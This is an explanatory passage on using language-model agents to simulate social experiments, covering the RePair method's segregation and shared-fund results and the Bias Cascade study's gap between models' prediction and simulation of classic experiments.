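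The block had 32 homes, and 30 per cent of its residents were Black at the start. Each run lasted twenty half-year periods. The researchers tested eight rules in twelve configurations, which combined four language models with different prompt wordings. The table gives the percentage of households that left per period. The last column shows whether the whole 90 per cent interval, which allows for chance variation between configurations, lay in the predicted direction.

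| Sentence added | Predicted gap | White | Black | Gap | Effect | Interval wholly as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | | |
| Aversion to being in the minority | Wider | 11.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Prejudice against other groups | Wider | 12.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Attraction to one's own group | Wider | 8.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Expectation that similar neighbours will leave | Wider | 10.4 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.1 | Yes |
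| Wish for an integrated neighbourhood | Narrower | 3.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Attachment to home and street | Narrower | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | No |
| Better opinion of new neighbours after contact | Narrower | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 | No |
| Reliance on neighbours to look after the block | Narrower | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.2 | No |

White households left more often than Black ones even without an added sentence. The baseline contains no rule about racial preferences, so this difference presumably came from the language models. RePair measures the effect of adding a sentence to the models' unwritten rules, but it does not identify those rules.

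One of the successes also depends on measuring the gap in percentage points rather than as a ratio. When households expected similar neighbours to leave, departures rose by about three quarters in both groups. This widened the gap by 2.1 percentage points, but white households were still about 1.7 times as likely to leave as Black households, as in the baseline, so the rule had almost no effect on the ratio.

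The behavioural records help to explain one of the failures. The sentence about contact should work by bringing neighbours together, but households that received it directed 34 per cent of their actions towards neighbours, compared with 43 per cent in the baseline. The simulation therefore did not test what happens when contact increases.

The researchers also built three other worlds, based on classic experiments on paying into a shared fund, group discussion and the spread of cooperation. Across all four worlds, the 90 per cent interval was entirely in the predicted direction for 12 of the 23 rules.

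### How much depends on the wording

The shared-fund world tests RePair's reliability most thoroughly, with 268 configurations and 26 wordings of each rule. Four participants each receive 20 credits a period and decide how many to contribute. Each contributed credit pays 0.4 credits to every participant, so the group receives 1.6 credits in total but the contributor loses 0.6. Participants can then pay to punish one another.

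One sentence told participants that they disliked ending a period with less than the others. The researchers predicted that this would make contributions more frequent, but half of the wordings made them less frequent. The sentence is ambiguous in this game, because the easiest way to avoid ending up with less than the others is to keep one's credits. A sentence's effect also depended on its position in a participant's description. A sentence about contributing roughly what one expects from others raised the share of decisions to contribute by 12 percentage points at the end of the description, but by only about four near the beginning.

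By contrast, telling participants to take the option that left them the most credits cut contributions by 78.6 points, and the position of this instruction hardly mattered. The instruction is almost an order not to contribute, so its consistent effect mainly shows that the models follow clear instructions.

Liu and colleagues also checked how many configurations a study needs. Random samples of four almost always identified the strongest rule, but samples of 20 matched the full data's conclusions about all five rules only 52 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned the ambiguous rule, whose average effect was close to zero. Still, the segregation results come from only twelve configurations, and the weaker results could easily change if more configurations were tested.

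### An effect without its mechanism

The world on how cooperation spreads shows most clearly why the fourth step matters. Sixteen participants play in groups of four for five periods, changing groups each time so that no two people meet twice. Between periods, they see what the members of their last group contributed. If generosity is contagious, people who have seen large contributions should give more to their next group, and cooperation should spread to people who never met the original givers.

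The sentence for this mechanism was "You tend to do what the people around you were doing." It raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits, from a baseline of 5.93, and the interval lay wholly in the predicted direction. But in the first period, before anyone had seen anyone else's contribution, participants with the sentence already gave 7.3 credits, compared with 5.7 without it. That difference of 1.6 credits rose only to an average of about 1.8 in the other four periods, so nearly all of the effect existed before contagion could have begun. The models may have responded to the sentence as a description of a cooperative sort of person.

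The estimate is a sound measure of what adding the sentence does in this simulation, since the matched runs rule out confounding and the prediction came first. But the process the sentence describes cannot have caused the first-period effect. Some contagion may have occurred later, and Liu and colleagues suggest testing for it by changing what participants can see. If hiding other people's contributions left the effect unchanged, contagion would not have caused any of it.

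The same thing could happen in a simulation of hiring. Suppose simulated recruiters are told that they tend to favour the applicants their colleagues favour, and the gap in interview rates between men and women widens by five percentage points. If the gap widens just as much for recruiters who have not yet seen a colleague's choice, imitation is not the reason. Making recruiters work separately would then not change the gap.

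In other cases, the behaviour occurred but did not lead to the predicted outcome. A sentence about saying what one really thinks raised the number of speaking turns in a group discussion from 2.5 to 6.2, but the group's opinions did not become more extreme. In the shared-fund game, a willingness to spend credits to make a point increased acts of punishment by 15.6 per run, from a baseline of 6.7. Participants then contributed slightly less often, but the average amount rose by 1.45 credits. Whether punishment increased cooperation therefore depends on the measure chosen, which is a good reason to register it in advance.

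Liu and colleagues present RePair as a way to screen explanations before testing them on people. They don't claim that the agents behave like real households.

### Predicting an experiment and acting it out

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, compared language models' knowledge of social experiments with their ability to simulate them. They chose 30 tasks based on classic studies and gave each to eight models in two forms. In one, the model read a description and predicted whether a change, such as allowing punishment, would raise or lower the outcome. In the other, the model played all the participants, with and without the change, and the researchers compared the results. The score depends only on direction:

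```
score = share of results in the right direction − share in the wrong direction
```

A score of 1 means that every result was in the right direction, and 0 means that as many were wrong as right. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for prediction and 0.453 for simulation. In its simulations, 66 per cent of results were in the right direction, 21 per cent were in the wrong direction, and the rest showed no difference. The other models' simulations scored between 0.140 and 0.307, and all eight models were better at predicting than at simulating.

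Some of the models' success at prediction may come from memorization, because their training text probably describes such well-known studies. But giving GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation raised its score only to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance. Rewording the role-play instruction had a larger effect, with scores ranging from 0.220 to 0.593.

Zheng and colleagues propose that errors enter at two points and accumulate in a "bias cascade". The first point is between what a person thinks and what they do. In one task, twelve readers voted in turn on a comment about library opening hours. GLM-5.3 had correctly predicted that an early upvote would attract more upvotes. But when it played the readers, all twelve upvoted the comment whether its score started at −1, 0 or +1, so the starting score could make no difference. RePair's calibration step should catch a problem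 like this, where the outcome has no room to rise.

The second point concerns the step from individual actions to their combined result. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with two participants who each choose 0 or 1 at random and then choose again. The first always repeats the original choice. The second also repeats if the first's choice is hidden, so the two match half the time. Suppose that when the second participant can see the first's choice, a human copies it and a language model does the opposite. Human pairs then always match and model pairs never do, although each participant still chooses 1 half the time. A researcher who compared models with humans one at a time would find perfect agreement, even though seeing the first participant's choice has the opposite effect on how often the pairs match.

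If errors accumulate, simulations should do worse when more steps separate the change from the outcome. Zheng and colleagues sorted the tasks into four levels, from a single action to processes that involve strategic expectations or build up over generations. With each additional level, the simulated effect, measured in the direction of the human effect, fell by about half a standard deviation. The decline appeared only where the model had predicted the result correctly, which fits the idea that models lose accurate knowledge over the intervening steps.

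The evidence for a cascade is still indirect. The researchers assigned the levels by hand, and tasks with longer chains may be harder for other reasons. Some tasks are also clear exceptions to the pattern. The library task, at the lowest level, scored zero on average across the eight models, while a task at the highest level, about groups that solve problems with only occasional contact, scored a perfect 1. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify the intermediate stages, because the original studies did not record enough about what participants thought or how they would have responded to one another under other conditions. They measured a gap between prediction and simulation and offer the cascade as a possible explanation, but do not claim to have shown that it caused the failures.

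The scores also have limits, because each task takes its correct answer from one classic study, which may not hold for other populations, and any difference, however small, counts as a direction. But the gap is large and appears in every model, so a good record at forecasting survey experiments does not justify trusting a simulation of people who interact. The simulations did worst on tasks about networks and communication, averaging 0.011. This is a bad sign for using language models to study policing or online dating, where each decision affects later ones.

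To check that the tasks were possible, Zheng and colleagues asked GLM-5.3 to write explicit rules for the participants. A program that followed these rules scored 0.853, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.453 when it played the participants itself. GLM-5.3 had information about how each simulated environment worked and may have written rules that reproduce results it had memorized, so the program's score does not show that people follow these rules. But researchers can read a rule, compare it with what real recruiters or borrowers do, and delete it to see what changes.
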